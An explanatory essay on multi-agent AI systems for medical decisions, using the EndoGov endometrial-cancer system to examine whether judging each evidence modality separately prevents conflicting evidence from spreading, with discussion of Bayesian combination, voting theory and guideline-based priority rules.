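# Specialist AI agents with a governance agent: does judging each modality separately stop conflicting evidence from spreading?

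## The design and the question it raises

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical decisions divide a patient's evidence among several programs. One program reads the tissue image, another the gene test and another the clinical record, and each writes a report without seeing the others. A final program resolves any disagreements between the reports and makes the decision. In *EndoGov*, Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. They call the separation "epistemic independence" and present it as part of the solution to a known problem, in which plentiful evidence of one kind outweighs a rare but decisive finding of another.

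One patient in their data shows the failure. Under the microscope the tumour looked serous and high-grade, which usually means an aggressive cancer. But it carried a mutation in POLE, a gene for one of the enzymes that copy DNA and correct the copying errors. In 2013 The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large research project, sorted 373 endometrial tumours into four molecular groups. *Current Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers for Endometrial Cancer in Clinical Practice* reports that the POLE group made up 7% of them and that none of its cancers came back, whatever their grade.

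European guidelines therefore give the POLE mutation more weight than the tumour's appearance. According to *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer*, the previous edition put every POLE-mutated tumour up to stage II (roughly, one that has not spread beyond the uterus) in the low-risk group, regardless of grade or tissue type. *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma* (Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps that rule and advises no further treatment after surgery. It puts the low-risk group's five-year risk of recurrence below 8%. An early-stage tumour with abnormal p53 protein that has grown into the muscle of the uterus counts as high risk, with a recurrence risk of 25% or more, and the standard advice is radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. If a tumour has both abnormalities, the guidelines classify it by the POLE mutation.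 They give no firm advice on POLE-mutated tumours past stage II, where data are scarce.

So in early-stage disease, a system that relies on microscope findings could send a woman for radiotherapy and chemotherapy she does not need. Such cases are uncommon. *Incorporating Molecular Classification When Stratifying the Survival Risk of Patients* cites a cohort of 594 patients in which 3.7% of the high-risk group was reclassified as lower risk because of a POLE mutation.

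### What the programs are

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it receives. That text, called the prompt, usually contains both instructions and the material to work on. Many current models also accept images. A modality is a kind of evidence with its own form and source, such as an image, a gene test or a clinical record.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The agents in these medical systems do far less. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed systems in which several agents evaluate something together, and found that a named agent could be a prompt that assigns a role, a chain of set steps, a piece of fixed code or a component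 that calls other software. EndoGov's pathology agent is an image model that matches the slide to known tissue types, plus a language model that writes the matches into a form. Here, a specialist agent is any model or program that reads one modality and reports on it, and a governance agent is whatever receives the reports, resolves conflicts between them and issues or withholds the decision.

### Three ways to handle the tumour

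In single-model fusion, one model takes in the slide, the gene data and the record together and produces the risk group. Dai and colleagues write this as D(x) = f(x), where x is all the evidence, f the model and D the decision. Training adjusts f to minimise errors on average. Since only about one tumour in fourteen carries a POLE mutation, a model can score well while relying mostly on the slide's appearance, and the fusion model Dai and colleagues tried on this patient did predict high risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology*, warn that language models lose details from one modality in a very long prompt. In favour of fusion, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that a single agent keeps full access to everything it has seen, while agents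 that exchange messages have to compress the information they pass on. A fusion model could in principle learn that a POLE mutation changes the meaning of a slide that looks high-risk.

Another option is to let the agents discuss the case. Each starts with its own view, reads the others' and may revise. Dai and colleagues describe Mapis, a system for polycystic ovary syndrome whose agents reach consensus through rounds of discussion. With the POLE tumour, discussion could correct an error or spread one. The pathology agent might learn of the mutation and withdraw a high-risk verdict. Or the molecular agent might read a confident report of serous cancer and discount its own finding, for example by deciding that the mutation is not one of the 11 variants that the guideline treats as pathogenic. You and colleagues warn that the rule for ending a discussion has to keep a useful minority view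 from being lost in the consensus.

In EndoGov, the specialist agents work separately. For example, the pathology agent reports serous, high-grade tissue, the molecular agent reports a POLE mutation, and the clinical agent reports the stage. The governance agent looks up the guideline rules, finds that the POLE rule has top priority, and returns low risk. The decision is D(x) = G(P(x), R), where the specialists P turn the evidence x into reports and the governance agent G decides from those reports under the rules R.

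Zhang and colleagues used the same design for cancers of the stomach, bowel and gullet, with four specialist agents working in parallel, but their system handles conflicts differently. If the endoscopy and radiology agents assign stages that are more than one apart, the software flags the discrepancy and prompts the coordinating agent to recommend a tissue test instead of forcing a consensus.

| | Single-model fusion | Discussion among agents | Separate specialists, then governance |
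|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | One model sees all the evidence | Each agent sees its own evidence, then the other agents' views | Each specialist sees only its own evidence; the governance agent sees the reports |
| What settles a conflict | Whatever weighting the model has learned | Persuasion, a vote or a presiding agent | An arbitration rule, such as a fixed priority or referral to a person |
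| How the POLE case goes wrong | The model leans on appearance | The molecular agent gives way to the pathology agent | The molecular agent misses the mutation, or the rule ranks the reports badly |

### Conflict, propagation and two kinds of independence

A conflict exists when two modalities, or the reports on them, point to different decisions. Both findings can be correct. The POLE tumour is high-grade and carries the mutation, and the guideline determines which finding governs treatment, so a priority list can resolve the conflict. A priority list can't resolve the staging disagreement in the gastrointestinal system, because two different stages for the same tumour cannot both be right and somebody has to find out which is wrong.

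Propagation means that a wrong or outranked finding in one modality changes the reading of another modality or the final decision. It changes a reading when, for example, the molecular agent doubts a real mutation after reading the pathology report. It changes the decision when, for example, the governance agent receives a correct molecular report but still follows the conflicting pathology slide. Keeping the specialists apart prevents changed readings, but the arbitration rule must keep the governance agent from weighing the reports badly.

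Epistemic independence means that each specialist forms its judgement from its own evidence before seeing any other specialist's judgement. If specialist *i* has evidence xᵢ and writes report rᵢ, then rᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), where no other report is an input. A designer can enforce this by controlling what goes into each prompt, but the evidence may still reflect someone else's judgement. For example, the text agent in the gastrointestinal system extracts the suspected diagnosis from the patient's notes, and a doctor may have formed that suspicion after looking at the scan.

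Error independence is a statistical property that is harder to achieve. It means that one agent being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. If two agents each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If they always fail on the same patients, both are wrong in 10%, and their agreement adds nothing to either agent's report alone. This can happen even if neither agent sees the other's report. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends recording assessments before reviewers see one another's, but notes that nominally independent agents may share models, training data and systematic errors. He also recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

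### What changes when a designer splits the work

Moving from single-model fusion to separate specialists with a governance agent changes which model receives which evidence. It nearly always also adds an explicit procedure for settling conflicts, which the single model handled only through learned weights, and changes the inputs and computation. Specialists may have their own training and may pass on tidy summaries instead of the raw data the single model received, and several models run instead of one. Any of these changes could improve the result.

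Cancer specialists gave the gastrointestinal system a composite score of 4.60 out of 5, against 3.76 for a single model. The single model was the one most of Zhang and colleagues' agents use, and it had the same fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fairer. But it read all the modalities together and wrote the final report directly. The multi-agent system added intermediate summaries, a staging-conflict check, a rule-based check of treatments against laboratory values, and an endoscopy agent trained on more than 50,000 image-caption pairs. Any of these could have contributed to the 0.84-point gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from keeping the specialists apart.

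Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about multi-agent research in general, that earlier comparisons used different prompts, tools or computing budgets for the designs they compared. Their study keeps these equal across five designs that differ in who communicates with whom. But the way answers are combined also changes with the communication pattern. The "independent" agents send their answers to a collector that only joins them together, while the "decentralized" agents debate until they reach consensus. A difference between those two designs could therefore come from the debate or from the consensus rule.

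The rule can achieve a great deal even when the modalities aren't judged separately. A designer could leave the fusion model as it is and add one line of code that returns "low risk" whenever the record shows a qualifying POLE mutation. Dai and colleagues discuss this option, which they write as D(x) = R(f(x)), and object that it leaves a poorer audit trail and cannot guide evidence gathering. Both objections may be fair, but the patient with the serous-looking tumour would still get the right answer without any specialist judging a modality separately.

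### The experiment that would isolate separation

To find out what separate judgement contributes, a researcher would vary only whether the specialists see each other's reports, keeping the specialists, the evidence, the governance agent and the arbitration rule fixed. Each specialist first writes a report from its own modality. In the sealed condition, it then rereads its own evidence and may revise its report. In the shared condition, it does the same but also reads the other specialists' reports before deciding whether to revise. The governance agent decides from the revised reports in both conditions. The sealed condition includes a second reading so that the shared condition doesn't get an extra round of computation.

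The benefit of separation is then a difference between two error rates:

benefit = P(wrong decision | shared) − P(wrong decision | sealed)

A positive number favours separation. It could well be negative, because a shared report can correct a mistake as well as spread one. A molecular agent that learns that the slide conflicts with its result might recheck the result and find an error. The test cases should therefore include some in which the gene test is wrong and others in which the slide misleads. Comparing each specialist's first and revised reports would also measure propagation directly, as the number of correct readings that became wrong. That number could then be compared with the number of wrong readings that became correct.

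The experiment also has to report errors on conflicting cases separately, because accuracy and AUC (area under the curve) can both hide them. Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. AUC is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen case from one group above a randomly chosen case from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a population like that of the 2013 study, a system that misjudged every POLE-mutated tumour and nothing else would still be about 93% accurate.

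Most of the published evidence comes instead from component tests, or ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change. In a typical example, *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing public data, reports tests that remove one agent at a time while the coordinating program takes over its work. These tests show whether the agent's work was needed, but not whether the agent had to do it in isolation.

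Some studies come closer to testing separation. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan et al., 2026) calls three agents separately with an identical prompt about a software vulnerability, then combines their answers in one of four ways. This is almost the reverse of a test of separation, because the arbitration rule varies while the agents stay separate. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) tests Aegle, a system that interviews patients, without separate specialist reasoning. The hypotheses became less varied, and the risk of settling on one too early rose. That is consistent with the case for separation, although the largest loss in these tests came from removing the structured summary of the patient's condition, which is part of the input.

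Kim and colleagues also tested two designs with a coordinating agent, one of which adds limited messaging between the workers. The design without messaging did slightly better on financial analysis (63.1% against 60.4%) but worse on planning in a game (28.2% against 34.6%). These agents were not reading separate modalities, so the results are only a hint that whether messaging helps or hurts may depend on the task.

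Dai and colleagues tested the system without the rules, with a different language model behind the governance agent, and with a single model in place of the team. The specialists did not read one another's reports in any of these tests. The paper's example suggests that the effect of sharing reports would depend heavily on how the governance agent arbitrates. Under a rule that puts a POLE mutation above everything else, the pathology report has no influence once the molecular report names the mutation, so sharing reports can do harm only by changing what the molecular agent writes. A governance agent that weighs the reports by its own judgement would also respond to changes in the pathology report, including improvements. An experiment on sharing reports would need to test both kinds of arbitration.

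## What theory predicts when separate judgements are combined

Whether shared reports help or harm depends on how the governance agent combines them. Bayes' rule, the basic law for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a standard for combining them correctly. The clearest argument for keeping specialists apart is that sharing reports makes it easy to break this rule by accident.

### Counting the same evidence twice

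The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency in patients with the disease divided by its frequency in patients without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. For two findings, a and b:

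odds after both findings = prior odds × ratio of a × ratio of b

This multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent given the true state. Among patients who have the disease, knowing a must not help predict b, and the same must hold among patients who don't. The two findings can still be correlated across all patients, because the disease makes both more likely.

In an invented example, a woman's prior odds of an aggressive cancer are 1 to 4. Her slide looks bad, with a likelihood ratio of 6, and her gene test is reassuring, with a ratio of 0.1. The odds become 0.25 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.15, or a probability of 13%.

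Now suppose the molecular agent reads the pathology report before writing its own. It combines the slide with the gene test and correctly reports a ratio of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 for the two together. But the governance agent treats 0.6 as the result of the gene test alone and multiplies it by the pathology agent's 6. This counts the slide twice and gives odds of 0.25 × 6 × 0.6 = 0.9, or 47%, so a patient who is probably at low risk appears about equally likely to be at high or low risk.

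Partial leakage causes a smaller error. If the molecular agent includes only the square root of the pathology ratio, about 2.4, in its own ratio, the combined probability is 27%. Double counting can also make the probability too low. If each agent reads the other's first report, both return a ratio of 0.6, and the governance agent gets odds of 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, or a probability of 8%. This leads to the same decision as the correct probability, so a test that scored only decisions would miss the error.

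A governance agent that knew about the overlap could avoid this by using the molecular report alone, which gives the right answer, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Clemen (1987) studied this problem in *Combining Overlapping Information*, for a decision-maker whose experts share some of their information. With reports written in prose, though, the governance agent would have to guess how much of the pathology report the molecular report already includes, unless each modality was judged separately.

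However, it doesn't make the multiplication valid, and the multiplication is probably invalid for the POLE tumour. The lack of recurrences in the 2013 study's small POLE group suggests that a bad-looking slide means much less once a reader knows about the mutation. If the slide's ratio falls from 6 to about 1, the odds are 0.25 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.025, a probability of about 2%. The governance agent has to make this correction, because the pathology agent doesn't know about the mutation.

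### Following the crowd

Double counting happens only if the governance agent misinterprets its inputs. In 1992, economists showed in two separate papers that a group can waste information even when every member reasons perfectly.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reasons that the first hint cancels out her own, and goes to A too because of the 51%. She would have done so whatever her hint, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and the third person does the same. All 100 end up at A. If the second person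 had followed her own hint, the third would have chosen B, and so would everybody after that.

Banerjee concludes that a group can do better when some of its members are allowed to use only their own information. People who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Such a restriction is very close to what EndoGov's designers mean by epistemic independence.

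*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives formulas for the accuracy lost when people see earlier decisions before making their own. In its model, each person also gets a private signal that is right with probability p. With three agents and p = 80%, the first follows its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two decisions match, the third agent copies them regardless of its own signal, which economists call an informational cascade. The first two agents both choose correctly 72% of the time, both choose wrongly 12% of the time, and split 16% of the time. After a split the third agent relies on its own signal, so overall it is right in 72% + (0.8 × 16%) = 84.8% of cases. A majority vote of three separate decisions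 would be right in 89.6%. Adding more agents to the sequence barely helps, because even an endless one settles on the wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

The loss arises because agents see earlier decisions without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a version in which people see their predecessors' signals, where a long enough run of contrary signals reverses a mistake. With three agents, the last would see all three signals, side with the majority, and be right 89.6% of the time, the same as in the separate vote. In this model, sharing only verdicts lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points.

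The model fits the POLE case poorly because everyone in the model has equally good information. In the invented example, the pathology report raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, and the molecular agent's own result then lowers them to 0.15. A molecular agent that reasoned well would still conclude that the risk was low after reading the alarming report. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that cascades break easily when people's signals differ in quality. Cascade theory therefore explains the failure only if the molecular agent underrates its own test.

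### What a vote is worth

The usual justification for settling disagreements by majority vote is a theorem that the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If judges make errors independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If that probability is below one half, a bigger panel does worse.

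If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Correlated errors shrink this gain. Write r for the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Averaging n judges' scores then gives only as much precision as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

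effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to panels of language models and credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. With r = 0.5, three judges are worth 3/2 = 1.5 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth less than two. In practice, Kohli's nine language-model judges were worth about two votes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that dependent sources estimating a quantity are equivalent to fewer independent ones.

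The effective number describes the precision of an average, and the accuracy of a majority vote needs a separate calculation. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading signals, derives it for three judges by assuming that some cases are harder than others and that the judges err independently within each level of difficulty:

majority accuracy = p(p + r(1 − p))(3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r)

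With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5 this gives 81.6%. Correlation has wiped out most of the 9.6-point gain over a single judge.

Even that figure depends on the assumption about difficulty. As Zhang points out, the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all three are right together. Kaniovski (2008) describes a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy, and shows how to compute the highest and lowest possible accuracy. For three judges at 80% with r = 0.5, the panel's accuracy can be anywhere from 72% to 88%. At 72%, no judge errs alone. When there are errors, usually two judges make them together and outvote the third, so the panel does worse than any one of its members. At 88%, the judges err either alone, which the vote corrects, or all at once. A designer who measured only pairwise correlations couldn't tell which of these panels they had.

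A more basic problem is that Condorcet's theorem also assumes all judges answer the same question with the same reliability, which justifies counting them equally. Specialist agents hold evidence of very different strength. Suppose that in the earlier example a clinical agent adds a mildly worrying record with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Two of the three specialists now have evidence for high risk, so a majority vote returns high risk. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 0.225, or an 18% probability of high risk. The vote is wrong because it ignores the strength of the gene test, and it would be wrong even if the specialists' errors were independent.

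### What a report leaves out

A single model that reads all the raw evidence has no reports to combine. A theorem called the data processing inequality favours this design. Let Y be the correct answer, C the complete evidence and M the messages that the specialists write from it. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the average amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

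I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In other words, rewriting the evidence can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove that a single model with the complete evidence can achieve an error rate no higher than that of the best possible governance agent that sees only the specialists' messages. The single model could write the same messages for itself and apply the same decision rule, so it would be right just as often, and it might also find a better rule. The argument counts against specialists that discuss the evidence as well as those that work separately, as long as the agent that decides sees only what others have written.

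But the theorem compares ideal readers. Real models can overlook things in long or cluttered inputs, which Tran and Kiela represent as a single model working from a damaged copy of C. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this damaged copy is better than a good set of messages. For the bound to hold in practice, *PACE* (2026) requires that both designs get the same total reasoning budget and that the single agent's reasoning doesn't deteriorate as its input gets longer. It adds that teams can get around the bound when a task requires divided contexts or outside tools working in parallel. Extra training can also get a team around the bound, because an endoscopy agent trained on thousands of images may extract more from a picture than a general model can, even though the picture contains the same information for both.

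Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the choice as a trade-off. They study chains of agents in which each sends a message to the next. If messages could be of any length, an agent could pass on everything it had seen, and the team could reproduce whatever a single agent does. They conclude that the differences come from compression:

gain from the team = context removed − β × useful information lost

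The weight β rises with the ability of the model that receives the message. A weak model benefits from a short, clean summary, but missing details matter more for a strong model because it could have coped with the clutter. The formula counts all removed context as a benefit, even when it was useful, and β sets the penalty for losing it. β represents a model's capability, which a designer can't simply look up, so the formula is better at explaining results than predicting them.

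*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the information lost between evidence and action into what is lost when the sender writes the message, when the receiver interprets it, and when the receiver acts on that interpretation. With the POLE tumour, the molecular agent might leave the mutation out of its report. The governance agent might misread the report, or read it correctly and still follow the slide. If two governance agents receive identical reports, any difference in how much relevant information reaches their decisions must come from the last two steps. A researcher could use this comparison to separate faults in the governance agent from faults in the specialists.

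### Two findings that matter only together

In the worst case, writing verdicts destroys all the useful information. Suppose a disease is present only when two findings differ, and the four combinations below are equally common.

| Finding A | Finding B | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no |
| absent | present | yes |
| present | absent | yes |
| present | present | no |

One specialist sees only A. Whether or not A is present, B is equally likely to be present or absent, so the probability of disease is 50%. The specialist for B is in the same position. Each finding has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the governance agent multiplies even prior odds by 1 twice and still gets even odds. Voting, better weights and more judges per finding can't change that. Yet anyone who sees both findings knows for certain whether the disease is present, because the pair carries one bit of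 information about the disease, although each finding alone carries none.

The specialists can prevent this loss without seeing each other's reports if they report only their findings, "A present" and "B absent", and let the governance agent look up the conclusion in the table. They remain epistemically independent because each still judges only its own evidence.

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the findings are independent given the true state. When they are, each specialist can reduce its evidence to a single likelihood ratio and the governance agent loses no information. The example violates this assumption because, among patients with the disease, A is present exactly when B is absent. Separate verdicts therefore lose more information the more the meaning of one modality changes with another. Few diseases will behave like the table, but the POLE mutation does change what a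 high grade means.

Reporting findings works only if the specialist knows which findings matter and can describe them. A pathology agent might detect a tissue pattern that is important only alongside a certain mutation, and its report form might have no field for it. If the agents discussed the case, the molecular report could prompt the pathology agent to look at the slide again. A governance agent that sent questions back to the specialists could provide much of the same benefit, although a pointed question would reveal something about the other reports.

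### Why a fixed priority behaves differently

In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak argue that specialist models usually disagree because they have access to different information, and that averaging treats these disagreements as noise. In the invented example, the slide alone implies a 60% chance of aggressive cancer and the gene test alone implies 2%. Their average is 31%, well above the 13% that Bayes' rule gives. If the molecular agent has read the pathology report and raised its estimate to 13%, the average rises to 37%. A pathology agent that was 99% sure of aggressive cancer could push the average past 50% by itself.

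A fixed priority rule stops at the first decisive finding. Once the molecular agent reports a qualifying mutation in an early-stage tumour, therefore, neither an overconfident pathology agent nor double counting can change the result.

Ignoring the other reports is harmless only if they couldn't have changed a correct decision. Suppose a doctor would treat the woman as high-risk at odds above 0.5. The gene test lowers her odds from 0.25 to 0.025, so the remaining findings would need a combined likelihood ratio above 20 to justify treating her as high-risk. If no realistic set of findings exceeds 20, the priority rule and Bayes' rule agree for every patient with the mutation; otherwise, the priority rule is wrong for the patients whose findings do. The European guidelines imply that such findings don't occur in POLE-mutated tumours up to stage II.

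The rule also depends entirely on the top-ranked report. Suppose the molecular agent detects every real mutation and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other tumours. If 7% of tumours have the mutation, then 1,000 patients produce 70 true reports and about 9 false ones. Roughly one in eight patients with a reported mutation doesn't have it, and the rule assigns her to the low-risk group even if her slide looks alarming. A governance agent that weighed the slide against the test could send some of these results back for checking. Separating the specialists doesn't protect these patients, because the error starts in the top-ranked report.

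### Voting on reasons or on results

Guideline rules often have several conditions, so a designer who uses votes has to choose what the agents vote on. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three agents who each review a whole case could face the same kind of decision under the POLE rule, which classes a tumour as low-risk only if it has a qualifying mutation and is at stage II or below.

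| | Qualifying mutation? | Stage II or below? | Low risk under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's judgements are consistent, but by majority vote the agents accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The patient is therefore classed as low-risk if the agents vote on the conditions, but not if they vote on the conclusion.

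Whether it is more accurate to vote on the conditions or on the conclusion depends on the patient. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80% of the time and all the errors are independent. For a patient who meets both conditions, voting on the conditions gives the right answer 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion gives it 70% of the time. For an early-stage patient without the mutation, the figures are 91% and 93%. Voting on the conditions finds more of the rare patients who could avoid treatment, but makes slightly more mistakes among the others.

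List and Pettit prove that the inconsistency extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that accepts any combination of rational judgements and treats all judges and all questions alike can guarantee collective judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. A workable system therefore has to relax at least one of these requirements. It can give one member the power to decide, as happens when a governance agent has free judgement. It can rank some questions above others and derive the rest, as voting on the conditions does. Or it can encourage the judges to converge before they vote, which is an argument for discussion, though it sacrifices the independence that the jury theorem needs.

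EndoGov avoids the basic form of the paradox because a single specialist judges each condition, so there is no vote on a condition that could conflict with another result. The problem would return if each specialist also recommended a risk group and the governance agent counted the recommendations. For example, the pathology and clinical agents might both recommend high risk even though the reported mutation and stage together met the rule for low risk.

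A system can also give up completeness and leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit cite a result that the accepted answers to k questions are guaranteed to be consistent if each is supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the judges. The table has three questions, so more than two thirds of the judges must agree, which means all three agents. They are not unanimous in any column, so the system would withhold a decision and refer the patient to a doctor.

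## EndoGov, the system that states the claim

Dai and colleagues use the term "epistemic independence" only once. Most of their paper is about how EndoGov assigns patients to one of four groups by risk of recurrence (low, intermediate, high-intermediate or high) and how often it chooses the right group. They tested it on 541 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas and 95 from a second collection, CPTAC.

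### What the specialists report

The pathology agent starts with UNI, an image model that turns a tissue slide into a long list of numbers. The agent compares this list with prototypes. Each prototype is the average list for training slides with one diagnosis, such as serous cancer or grade 3 endometrioid cancer (endometrioid is the most common type). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so 1 means they point in the same direction. A language model then writes the closest matches into a form. The closest prototype has the right tissue type for 82% of patients. Most mistakes confuse grade 2 with grade 3, a distinction human pathologists also disagree on.

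The molecular agent sorts tumours into four subtypes by working down a list:

1. If POLE is mutated, the tumour is POLE-mutated.
2. Otherwise, if the tumour lacks a working mismatch-repair system, which also corrects copying errors in DNA, it is mismatch-repair deficient (MMRd).
3. Otherwise, if the p53 protein is abnormal, it is p53-abnormal.
4. Otherwise, it has "no specific molecular profile" (NSMP).

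Concin and colleagues recommend the same order for tumours with several abnormalities. When a tumour has both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53, the molecular agent settles that conflict first, so the governance agent receives the tumour simply as POLE-mutated.

If the patient's record contains direct test results, the agent copies them and assigns them a confidence of 1. Otherwise, it uses RNA, the molecules that cells make from their active genes. A model called scGPT turns the RNA data into numbers, and the agent picks the subtype with the most similar average profile. This is a substitute for direct testing, because RNA shows only the after-effects of a POLE mutation. The agent records which source it used.

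The clinical agent summarises the patient's age, stage and other table entries. It adds flags for deep growth into the muscle of the uterus and for tumour cells in blood or lymph vessels.

Most of this is fixed calculation. Code that copies a POLE result from a record would copy the same result even if it also received an alarming pathology report. So judging each modality separately does little to stop conflicting evidence from spreading in EndoGov. Separation would matter more in a system whose specialists reason freely about ambiguous evidence, but EndoGov's results are of little use for judging such systems.

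### From three reports to one decision

The governance agent extracts six fields from the reports: molecular subtype, stage, tissue type, grade, growth into the muscle and vessel invasion. It then checks them against 12 rules. Each rule r has a priority number p(r), and the matching rule with the lowest number decides:

r* = argmin p(r), over all the rules that match the patient

A POLE mutation has priority 1 and leads to low risk. Abnormal p53 has priority 2 and leads to high risk. Advanced stage and aggressive tissue types have priority 4 and also lead to high risk. If two rules with the same priority disagree, the system chooses the higher risk group.

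Dai and colleagues call this the hard path. It handled 279 of the 541 patients, without a language model and in milliseconds. The other 262 patients matched no hard rule and went to the soft path, where software first applies the guideline's risk table, which combines factors such as stage, grade and vessel invasion. If the software's confidence is below a threshold, a language model reasons from the patient's fields and from passages retrieved from 25 guideline and consensus documents. This model, which was GPT-4o in the main experiments, cannot overrule a hard rule.

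A validator then recalculates the risk group from the extracted fields and corrects any decision that contradicts a matching rule. Dai and colleagues tested it on 26 deliberately faulty cases, some with contradictory decisions and some with missing fields, and it caught all of them. In the main test it intervened for 261 patients, mostly to apply a hard rule rather than to correct a language model's mistake. But the validator uses the same fields as the governance agent, so it can't detect a mutation that the molecular agent missed.

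### Two patients

The patient with the serous-looking, POLE-mutated tumour is TCGA-AP-A051. Her pathology report matches the priority 4 rule for aggressive tissue types, which would classify her as high risk, but the POLE rule outranks it. The system returns low risk with a confidence of 1, and the validator accepts the result.

The word "serous" is a little surprising here, because every POLE-mutated tumour in the original Cancer Genome Atlas series was endometrioid, according to *TCGA Molecular Prognostic Groups of Endometrial Carcinoma*. But such tumours can look serous. *Clinicopathological analysis of endometrial carcinomas harboring somatic POLE exonuclease domain mutations* describes 25 of them, 17 from the atlas. Of these 25, 24 had endometrioid features, but 28% had areas with cell nuclei abnormal enough to raise concern about serous cancer. EndoGov's example may therefore be an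 endometrioid tumour that only resembles a serous one. If so, the pathology report is partly wrong, and the priority rule protects the patient from an error as well as from a correct but outranked finding.

The soft-path example, TCGA-D1-A17N, has a grade 2 endometrioid tumour at stage IA with no specific molecular profile. Her slide also resembled the grade 3 prototype, and the three specialists recommended three different risk groups:

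| Specialist | Recommendation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | high-intermediate | 0.5 |
| Molecular | intermediate | 0.6 |
| Clinical | low | 0.9 |

No hard rule matches. The governance agent retrieves 20 guideline passages, finds that a grade 1 or 2 endometrioid tumour with this subtype and stage is low-risk, and returns low risk, which is the reference label. A majority vote would have had no winner. A confidence-weighted average, with the groups scored 0, 1 and 2 from low to high-intermediate, would have been (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.8, which rounds to intermediate.

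The governance agent reached the right answer by using grade 2 rather than the pathology agent's uncertain hint of grade 3. Grade 2 presumably came from the clinical record, which already included a human pathologist's reading. With grade 3, the guideline table would have given intermediate risk, so the outcome depended on which source the agent used. Dai and colleagues describe no rule for choosing between two sources for the same field.

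### Where the rules depart from the guidelines

The 12 rules come mainly from two documents. One is the 2021 edition of the joint European guidelines, which ESGO's *Endometrial Cancer Pocket Guidelines* (2021) condense. The other is *Endometrial cancer*, the European Society for Medical Oncology guideline by Oaknin, Bosse and colleagues (2022). The EndoGov paper's first author translated the guideline tables into rules, and a second researcher checked them. A review by three cancer specialists is planned, and comparing the printed rules with their sources shows why it is needed.

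| Priority | Finding | EndoGov's printed rule | The two guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation, any stage | low | low at stages I and II, unsettled after that |
| 2 | Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into muscle | high-intermediate | intermediate |
| 3 | MMRd, stage II or above | high-intermediate | high from stage III |
| 4 | Serous or undifferentiated tissue | high | high only with growth into muscle |
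| 10 | MMRd, stage IA or IB | intermediate | low for most low-grade tumours at stage IA |

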